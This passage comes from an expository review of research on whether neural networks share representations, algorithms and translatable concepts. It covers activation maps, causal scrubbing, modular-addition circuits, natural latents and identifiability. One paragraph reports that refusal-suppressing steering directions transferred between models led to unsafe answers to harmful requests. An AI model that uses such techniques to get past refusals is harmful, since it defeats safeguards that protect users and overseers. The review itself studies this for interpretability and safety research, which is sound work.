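Tokenizers are one possible cause. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) mapped one model's final activations into another's and used the second model's output step to turn them into text. Across 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text identically. Gemma did badly with other model families, and its tokenizer had little overlap with theirs. But final activations are close to predicting particular tokens, so tokenizers may matter less halfway through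 a model. Gorbett and Jana also got good text from Apertus using activations mapped from Mistral-Nemo. So a model that fails against Llama can match another model, and the rejected candidates may form groups of their own.

Other studies have found matches in the families that the screen rejected. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, described each direction by its similarity to the activations for 300 fixed prompts, so that directions from different models could be compared. For ten properties, directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Gemma was the exception, at 0.19. Even in Gemma, a probe trained on the other families ranked mathematical texts above others with an AUROC of 0.97. Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary also included a Gemma 3 model.

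Armstrong and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. They used six Llama or Qwen models and five Gemma, Mistral or Phi models. Their maps at half depth explained 0.47 of the variance on average over all 110 ordered pairs. If the 60 maps between the two groups had explained none of it, the average could not have exceeded 50/110, or 0.45, even with perfect maps within each group. Some maps between the groups must therefore have explained some of the variance, though this was for activations on complete questions rather than arbitrary stretches of text.

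The negative values in the table also suggest a problem with the procedure. A linear map fitted to unrelated data with d inputs and n examples should explain about −d/(n − d) of the variance on new data. With 40,000 examples and 4,096 inputs, that is −0.11, and a penalty on the weights brings it closer to zero. Four of the five rejected models fall in this range. Two language models given the same text should have more in common than that, since both should at least represent the latest word. The text positions may not have lined up. The published check that texts ended at token boundaries covers only the six models that the study went on to use. A few extreme activations could also have spoiled the fit, especially for Apertus. Repeating the screen with Armstrong and colleagues' method, which scales every activation to length 1, would test whether extreme activations were the cause.

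Until someone does so, the screen supports neither a claim that all language models share a common space nor a claim that they fall into two kinds.

### Features at different depths

The screen compared every model at half depth, but a feature may affect a model's output at a different depth. Armstrong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction had no effect at any strength when applied a quarter or halfway through the model, but could make it refuse every harmless request when applied at three quarters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction worked fully at a quarter and at half depth, but hardly at all at three quarters. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families, which may be why Mistral and Phi did better in their study than in the screen.

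Oozeer and colleagues had also mapped a single pair of layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead let the map learn which layers correspond. Their method, MATCHA, first builds a mixture for each layer ℓ of the receiving model:

mixtureₗ = Σⱼ αₗⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the sending model's activation at layer j. The weights α are positive, add up to 1 for each receiving layer and depend on the input. A second map, the same for every layer, then converts the mixture into the receiving model's space.

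MATCHA was trained on 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Its weights mostly followed relative depth, so middle layers drew on middle layers, but each layer drew on a band of several. The right text was the nearest match 81 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 76 percent for pairing layers by relative depth alone. The gain was largest between models from different families, though pairs with Gemma still did worse than the rest.

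The benefit for probes was smaller. When predicting whether a model was about to give a false answer, probes transferred with MATCHA had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for those transferred by relative depth and 0.5 for guessing. Sudakov and colleagues also transferred steering directions that suppress refusal. On all three sets of harmful requests, the directions transferred with MATCHA led to unsafe answers more often than those transferred with the other methods.

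A map can draw on a band of source layers even if the feature isn't spread across them. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold much of the same information, so mixing them may only average out noise. Sudakov and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest source layer made matches worse, but they tested this on a map trained to use mixtures. Training a new map with one freely chosen source layer per receiving layer would be a fairer comparison. Steering both models at every depth would then show whether the layers the map pairs are also the layers where the feature affects the output.

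## Whether two networks use the same algorithm

Two networks can share every feature that a probe can find and still combine those features in different ways. The seventh criterion therefore requires both networks to compute the same intermediate quantities and use them in the same roles. In October 2024, a researcher with a background at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested on a web forum that someone try to match the internal structure of two models trained to predict the same text. The researcher was unsure what to require of such a match, but thought that it should ideally be a *mechanistic correspondence*, meaning an argument from both models' internals for why they give the same outputs on the same inputs.

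The argument takes one line of algebra for networks A and B in the worked example. Any such argument about large trained networks will be approximate, so researchers need to check it with experiments. The forum proposal was to do this with a method called causal scrubbing.

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test for explanations of a single network. Researchers represent the network as a graph of computations and the explanation as a simpler graph, then state which part of the network performs each step of the explanation.

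Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. One explanation of how it works might be that part P checks the first number, part Q checks the second, and part R combines the results. If so, when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), replacing P's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) should not affect performance, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The third number plays no role in the explanation, so it can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation permits, working backwards from the output, and measures how well the network performs.

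In network B, if g1 alone carried the answer, we could replace g2 with its value from another input, g2′, without changing the output. But this swap puts the output off by (g2′ − g2)/√2. The mean square of this error is 1, as large as if the network always answered zero. If the direction (0.71, 0.71) carries the answer instead, we replace only the component at right angles to it, and the output stays exactly right. Network A passes the same test with h1. Both networks therefore fit the explanation "find h1 and report it", but the test doesn't show whether that explanation is detailed enough.

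A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. It scored them on a scale where 100 percent is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance with shuffled labels. An explanation of what three attention heads contribute, and of how two of them compute it, scored 88 percent. Adding an explanation of how the third head computes its part lowered the score to 72 percent.

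The team also tested the usual account of *induction*, in which a model that has read "Harry Potter" continues a later "Harry" with "Potter". In a two-layer model, this account recovered 35 percent of performance, and a version with several extra pathways recovered 86 percent. Saying that two language models "both do induction" therefore doesn't establish that they use the same algorithm, because the usual account may leave out most of what makes either of them work.

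Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the test data, as fur and dog bodies might. An explanation can also pass the test while omitting a circuit that counteracts the one it describes. The method's developers later commented that they had stopped working on interpretability because of the method's poor scores, and that they were confused about what the scores meant.

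To compare two networks directly, researchers could use one as the explanation of the other. They would swap an activation in network X only between inputs for which the matching part of network Y has the same value. But causal scrubbing requires Y's values on the two inputs to be exactly equal, and real activations almost never are, so researchers would have to decide how close the values must be. It is easier to explain both networks by an algorithm that a person can write down, which is possible for some small tasks.

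### Adding around a clock

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, which is addition modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer learns to add in this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method the *Clock* algorithm. For addition modulo p, it has three steps:

1. Place each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the *frequency*, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
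2. Add the angles of the inputs a and b by multiplying their coordinates: cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and similarly for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, which learned the Clock. In another they fixed the attention, which the Clock needs for its multiplication, and this network learned what they call the *Pizza* algorithm. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the sum, and the network can get from there to the answer using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. Its score for c is

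|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, both 10 + 3 and 0 + 1 equal 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 0 + 1. The Pizza fails completely for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because their average is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

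Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles and learn to add, so comparing their circles or their answers would not tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by removing some of their circles. When only one circle was left in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. With three circles, that network answered 91.4 percent of sums correctly, while the Clock network answered all of them correctly. Changing the width or the strength of attention switched networks abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

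Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to other operations, such as carrying out one reordering of five objects after another. They found that a network gives each of the 120 reorderings a matrix M, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two reorderings. To combine reorderings a and b, it scores each candidate answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of M(a)M(b)M(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is right. Apart from a trivial case, there are six basic sets of such matrices. The network they studied most closely used two of them, which accounted for 85 percent of the variance in its scores, and removing the rest of the scores did not worsen its performance. Other networks used different sets, and differed in how many they used and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support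 weak but not strong universality.

In modular addition, choosing a set of matrices means choosing a frequency, and this choice can make most of the comparisons in earlier sections fail. Suppose one Clock network uses only frequency 3 to add modulo 59, and another uses only frequency 17. With frequency 3, the neighbours of 0 on the circle are 20 and 39, but with frequency 17 they are 7 and 52. The linear CKA between the two circles is zero, and no linear map turns one into the other. Yet the frequency-17 network puts the number 21t exactly where the frequency-3 network puts t, because 17 × 21 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 59. Multiplying every number by 21 also preserves sums, since 21a + 21b = 21(a + b). The two networks therefore perform the same computation with the numbers relabelled.

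Real networks use several frequencies, so two networks may share some. But if each used three frequencies chosen at random from the 29 possible, they would share none 71 percent of the time.

### At what level the networks match

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to an evenly spaced set of numbers, called a *coset*.

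McCracken and colleagues found that neurons do something similar but less exact. They renamed the numbers for each neuron, as in the example with 21, so that every neuron had frequency 1. A typical neuron then responded to a run of neighbouring numbers, which they call an *approximate coset*. Each run contains many numbers, but the runs from several circles overlap most at the right answer.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, by their formula, five random frequencies are enough for a 90 percent chance that the right answer, with a score of 5, leads every wrong answer by more than 0.5. The number of frequencies did grow logarithmically in the Clock, Pizza and simpler networks they trained. One-layer networks without a learned embedding were an exception and used every possible frequency.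 Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduced this to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

Whether two of these networks match depends on the level of description.

| Level of description | Clock with frequency 3, Clock with frequency 17 | Clock and Pizza, both with frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where each number lies on the circle | Different | Same |
| How the network combines the two positions | Same | Different |
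| Overlapping approximate cosets give the answer | Same | Same |
| Addition modulo 59 | Same | Same |

Neither pair is simply more alike than the other, so the levels of matching have no single order. The right level depends on what the match is for. A probe for a number's position can carry over from one network to another only if both use the same frequencies. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to know whether it runs the Clock or the Pizza. The abstract algorithm leaves out that difference, but we can use it to predict roughly how many circles to expect in a network nobody has examined.

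The evidence for the abstract algorithm is also narrower than its name suggests. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition. For reorderings, they rely on Stander and colleagues (2024). That study examined networks trained under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues, and found circuits built from cosets instead of matrix products. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use cosets, exact or approximate, for every group operation.

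Language models also match at some levels and not at others. *Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2025) compared transformers with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier words. Most dictionary features were similar in the two designs, and Mamba's induction circuits had the same structure as those of transformers. But Mamba writes information about a token into its summary while processing the next token, so comparing activations at the same position could miss that the two circuits handle repeated words in the same way.

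### Comparing algorithms without knowing them

In the arithmetic examples, someone had to work out each algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to skip this step. They call a description of a network's algorithm an *interpretation*, and any network that fits the description an *implementation* of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score that they call *congruity*. For networks X and Y, it works as follows:

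1. Find parts of each network that have no effect on its behaviour in the task.
2. Alter or remove some of those parts. The result is a variant that should have the same interpretation as the original. Make two variants of X and two of Y.
3. Check whether a variant of X is closer to the other variant of X or to a variant of Y. The distance is the error of the best linear maps between their activations, in both directions. Count 1 if the two variants of X are at least as close, and 0 if not.
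4. Do the same starting from a variant of Y.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 n times and add up the counts to get s. The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variants of X and Y are indistinguishable, a variant is closer to its own kind in half of the comparisons, so s = n and the congruity is 1. If a variant is always closer to its own kind, s = 2n and the congruity is 0. If there are ten rounds and a variant is closer to its own kind in 13 of the 20 comparisons, the congruity is 1 − |1.3 − 1|, or 0.7.

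Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it. Four sort the list before checking it, and two look for duplicates without sorting. They converted each program into a transformer, then trained 100 networks of various sizes to respond to interventions the way that transformer does. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate.

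Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting ones. If the 0.43 includes each algorithm's comparison with itself, and those four scores are near 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24. Even so, the score distinguished the six algorithms and reflected the broader similarity among those that sort.

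This success may not carry over to networks that learn their algorithms through ordinary training. Sun and Toneva trained all 100 networks for an algorithm to imitate one transformer, which probably made their activations easy to map onto one another. Ordinary training could produce the two Clock networks with frequencies 3 and 17. Altering their unimportant parts would not change their frequencies, and no linear map relates their circles, so a variant of one network would almost always be closer to other variants of that network than to variants of the other. Their congruity would therefore be near zero, even though both run the Clock. A Clock and a Pizza with the same frequency would probably score higher because they share a circle.

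Sun and Toneva's theory allows for such cases. They prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most the distance between the networks' representations plus several other terms. One of these terms is how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. This term is large for the Clock, so similar representations guarantee little about how close the interpretations are. Sun and Toneva also acknowledge that the choice of alterations in step 2 sets the level of description. Researchers could add networks with other frequencies to the set of variants, but that would require knowing the algorithm, and the method is meant to work without that knowledge.

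They then applied congruity to language models of up to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium solve this task with the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

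But GPT-2 and Pythia models also differ in training data and design, which could make activations easier to map within a family than between families, regardless of which algorithms the models use. The result would be more convincing if congruity were high between the two families on a task they solve in the same way, or low between two models of one family that solve a task differently.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection by showing that one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits. Networks trained to combine reorderings may be a real example, since Chughtai and colleagues interpreted them as multiplying matrices and Stander and colleagues interpreted them as using cosets. Sun and Toneva respond by comparing whole sets of implementations instead of single circuits. This gives "equivalent" a clear meaning, but if a network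 fits two interpretations, so will variants that differ only in its unimportant parts. We therefore can't tell from a high score which interpretation the networks share.

The objection becomes more serious when researchers allow any function to link a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that, under mild assumptions, every network then implements every algorithm that gives the same answers. Similarly, if any function is allowed, raw pixels could predict every layer of an image classifier. Researchers who claim that two networks share an algorithm therefore have to restrict these functions as well as specify the level of description.

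### Similar representations, different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang ask whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and computed CKA between 14 of the models using activations at the last token of each problem. If models converge because they represent the world correctly, as the Platonic hypothesis suggests, their representations should be most similar on problems they solve. Instead, the average CKA was higher on problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830). Pairs of models that gave different answers also had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

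These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The two groups contained only 201 and 224 problems. With 201 inputs, even independent random activations in layers with 3,000 units would reach a CKA of about 0.94, though the chance level for real activations is probably lower. Neighbour overlap is less affected by width and was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). But untrained models scored higher than trained ones on both measures, so neither score alone is evidence of learned agreement.

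The pattern also differs between subjects. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for common sense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average only 0.02, so much of the overall gap of 0.067 may come from hard and easy problems having a different mix of subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

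Their main evidence that reasoning differs is a drop in CKA partway through the models. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the drop may depend on how they divided and paired the layers. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* provides evidence against such a difference. It reports that across 50 models from six families, the directions that reveal the answers to a benchmark's questions are strongly aligned, while those for different benchmarks are nearly at right angles.

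Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness correctly predicted another's 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed 1.5 percent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5 percent on a larger set. This shows that models make little use of a signal about their own correctness when answering. The experiment did not examine the quantities from which they work out an answer.

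Smaller networks better demonstrate that similarity need not mean a shared algorithm. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* reports moderate CKA between transformers and recurrent networks on artificial tasks even when all of them performed near chance. Since these networks had not solved the tasks, they could not share a way of solving them. Conversely, the Clock networks with frequencies 3 and 17 use the same algorithm but have a CKA of zero.

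Changing intermediate results inside the networks would test shared reasoning more directly. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of three boxes of four pens at two dollars a pen. In each of two models, researchers could find the activation that represents the number of pens, 12, and replace it with the activation from a problem with 15 pens. If both models then answer 30 dollars instead of 24, they both compute the number of pens and use it in the same role, even if their activations differ.

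## When a translation between two models is guaranteed

All the comparisons so far involve looking for a map between two given networks. The eighth criterion instead requires a theorem that a translation must exist whenever certain conditions hold, even for networks that nobody has trained yet.

The obstacle is *indeterminacy*, an idea that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with entirely different internal structures. Networks A and B in the worked example are a mild case, since a rotation relates them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes a harder one. Alice explains a long series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. They assign the same probabilities to the next number, but it isn't obvious that anything in Bob's network corresponds to the die's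 bias.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which something must. They treat Alice and Bob as agents with probabilistic models of two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the first 100 rolls and the next 100. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable Λ, which may differ completely between the two. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint probabilities. They also assume *mediation*, which means that within each model

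P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For example, if we know the die's bias, the first 100 rolls don't help us predict the next 100.

The other condition is *redundancy*, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph if we can learn it from any one of them. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a *natural latent* if it is redundant across the parts of a system and, once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one part from the others. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any two well-separated portions have the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion from those in the other.

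Their main theorem says that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Λ, and Λ′ consists of shared information. The exact version has a short proof:

1. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both equal Λ′.
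3. A quantity that is independent of an exact copy of itself cannot vary, because the copy would reveal its value.
4. Each value of Λ therefore goes with only one value of Λ′.

If Λ′ is Alice's variable and Λ is Bob's, Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's. For example, suppose two photographs show the same bicycle, which is either red or blue, in front of unrelated backgrounds. Alice's variable is the colour. Bob's might be the colour alone, the colour and the first background, or the whole first photograph. The colour can be recovered from any of these. If Alice's variable also included the first background, there would be no guarantee that it could be recovered from Bob's, because Bob might represent only the colour.

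Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is fixed, it can't vary along with X₂. To guarantee a translation, Alice's variable must be a function of each variable Bob might use, so it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Natural latents are therefore the only variables that mediate and have a guaranteed translation. Without the requirement to mediate, a constant would also qualify, because it is trivially a function of any variable, even though it explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

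Two natural latents of the same observations also determine each other. If directions in Bob's network mediate between the two sets of rolls, their activations must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If the activations along some directions can be worked out from either set of rolls alone, the bias determines those activations, though they might hold only part of it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2.

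### Measuring the errors in bits

Real observations seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip that comes up heads 99 percent of the time has 0.08 bits. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the cost of predicting with a distribution Q when the true one is P:

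D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

If a coin is fair but Q gives heads a probability of 90 percent, the divergence is 0.74 bits per flip.

The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The redundancy errors are H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one observation. The theorem then says that

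H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ mediation error + both redundancy errors.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 percent of the time. In those cases, nearly a full bit of uncertainty remains, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact figure is 0.058.

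Wentworth and Lorell first use 0.058 bits for both redundancy errors, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median, once we know the bias, is about 0.04 bits.

Carol's median is not a natural latent, because it carries little information about the bias and so leaves most of the connection between the batches unexplained. The theorem still covers it, because only the other variable in the translation has to mediate between the batches. A concept can therefore have a guaranteed translation without explaining everything two observations share.

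### Different data and slightly different predictions

Two agents rarely learn from the same data, but according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, they don't need to, as long as they agree about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about the rest of the world. This is still a demanding requirement for real networks. Even the compatible language models in the Universal Activation Bus study often predicted different next tokens.

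The approximate theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for differences between the agents' predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that such differences can make the translation fail. In one example, X₁ is a million random bits sent down a cable, and X₂ is the million bits that come out. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and X₂ = X₁. Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and X₂ is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

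For Alice, the whole message is very nearly a natural latent. Bob thinks the two ends of the cable share nothing, so for him an empty variable is very nearly one. Both variables meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits of information. The KL divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits. Longer messages widen the gap between the latent variables without increasing the divergence, so no general bound on that gap can depend on KL divergence alone.

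Calling this disagreement "tiny" is misleading, because Alice and Bob are nearly certain of opposite things, and sending one message through the cable would settle it. Some commenters on the essay also doubted that concepts *should* survive small updates. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can replace one theory of the brain with another that divides the brain up differently. The example of Alice and Bob still matters for neural networks, because language models are trained to minimise a loss that differs from a KL divergence only by a constant, so low loss in two models is not enough for the theorem to apply.

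As a partial repair, the essay constructs a noisier natural latent for each agent by resampling the observations. The agents still disagree about which values of this variable are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers another partial repair, showing that if a variable is natural for a weighted mixture of several models and remains so when the weights change, it is natural for each of the models. Neither variable in the cable example passes this test, because with equal weights the message is no longer redundant and the empty variable no longer mediates.

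The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide what they see into the same X₁ and X₂. This is less of a problem for researchers comparing networks, who can impose the same division on both. But the choice of division affects which concepts count as natural. For example, what all cats have in common is redundant across different cats, while one cat's genome is redundant across that cat's cells. The error bound also gets worse as the data is divided into more observations, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500, not as 1,000 separate observations.

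### Concepts that fail the conditions

Exact natural latents disappear with even a little noise. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), X₁ is a random bit, and X₂ is a copy of X₁ 99 percent of the time and an unrelated random bit otherwise. The mutual information between X₁ and X₂ falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but no informative variable is exactly redundant any more. Since X₁ = 0 can occur with either value of X₂, f₂ must have the same value for both, so it is constant.

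*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how close to natural a variable can be when X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Here the redundancy error is the information one observation adds about the variable after we have seen the other. If the variable mediates exactly, at least one of the two redundancy errors must be ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more. For a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.46 bits, and it approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. Allowing some mediation error makes smaller redundancy errors possible, but for closely correlated observations the best balance still leaves about a fifth of a bit of each kind of error.

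The same half bit appears in the die example. After Alice has seen a long run of rolls, an equally long second run halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. This gives her another half bit of information about the bias, however many rolls she has already seen. The exact bias, which Wentworth and Lorell offer as an intuitive example of a natural latent, therefore never becomes fully redundant.

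Coarser concepts do better. Carol's median, for example, has an error of 0.058 bits. This suggests that guaranteed translation is more plausible for broad distinctions than for exact quantities, which fits the evidence that text and vision models agree on categories but not on fine detail. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will require combinations of several natural latents, but it leaves these combinations to further work, and the present theorems don't cover them.

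### Where a network would store the variable

The theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is *some* function of Bob's, which is the loosest class of map. The guarantee can therefore hold even if Bob has only stored the raw text, just as an image classifier's representations are a function of the raw pixels.

The theorem can be applied to a transformer that predicts the second half of a text from the first. The network's only information about the first half is in the activations it computed for those tokens, so together these activations mediate between the first half and the network's prediction of the second. If the network's predictions are right, any concept that is redundant across the two halves must therefore be recoverable from the activations. But the theorem does little to locate the concept, which could be spread over many layers and tokens in a form that no linear probe can read.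 The network also need not use the concept as a separate quantity.

A guaranteed translation also doesn't imply a shared algorithm. In the earlier problem about three boxes of four pens at two dollars each, let X₁ be the problem and X₂ the correct answer, 24. The answer is a natural latent, since we can work it out from either observation and it accounts for everything they share. The number of pens, 12, is not, because 24 dollars could also be the price of eight pens at three dollars each. One network could multiply 3 by 4 first, while another could first work out the price of a box. The theorem guarantees that they share the answer, but not that they compute it in the same steps.

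Nobody appears to have published a test of mediation and redundancy on the activations of a trained network. In an online discussion of their paper, one of its two authors said that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably confused. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, however, predicts that as two observations overlap less, shared concepts should lose whole features one at a time instead of gradually blurring, and it suggests looking for this in neural networks.

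A simpler test could start with a concept such as a document's topic. Researchers could measure its redundancy by checking how well a probe identifies the topic from each half of the document alone. They could measure mediation by comparing how well a model predicts the second half when it knows only the topic and when it has read the first half. The topic would probably fail on mediation, because names and other details also carry over between halves. But it could still be redundant, which is enough to guarantee a translation into any variable that does mediate.

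### When equal predictions fix the last layer

Results on *identifiability* say much more about where and how two networks match, but they apply to fewer models. Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that assign probabilities in the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, f(x) is the final activation for the text x, and g(y) is the output vector for the token y. Many image classifiers have the same form.

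If two such models give the same probability to every output on every input, a linear map relates their final activations. To see why, take a reference token y₀ and compare its probability with that of another token:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. If the activations have m dimensions, choose m tokens and make the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the primes mark the second model, and therefore

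f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

The matrix in front of f′(x) is the same for every text, so it is the linear map we wanted. We translate the output vectors with the inverse transpose of this map, as we did when moving probes between networks.

The proof requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, m. It also requires *diversity*, which means that the activations span all m dimensions, and so do the differences between output vectors. A model like GPT-2 easily satisfies this because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Networks A and B don't, because their single output depends on only one direction.

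A linear map doesn't identify which directions are features, though the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries could if its conditions held. The result also covers only the last layer, and extending it to earlier layers is an open problem. It also requires the two models to give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained models never do. But Roeder and colleagues found that as models and datasets grew, the learned representations came closer to differing only by a linear map.

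### When nearly equal predictions are not enough

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. Its counterexample has two classifiers that arrange the classes around a circle in different orders. In each classifier, the activations for a class lie close to the direction of that class's output vector. Lengthening the output vectors makes both classifiers more confident and their probabilities almost identical, without moving the activations. But no linear map can turn one order into the other.

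The table shows the results of a simulation. The *mean canonical correlation* is 1 if a linear map relates the two sets of activations perfectly, and 0 if no weighted sum of one set correlates with any weighted sum of the other.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

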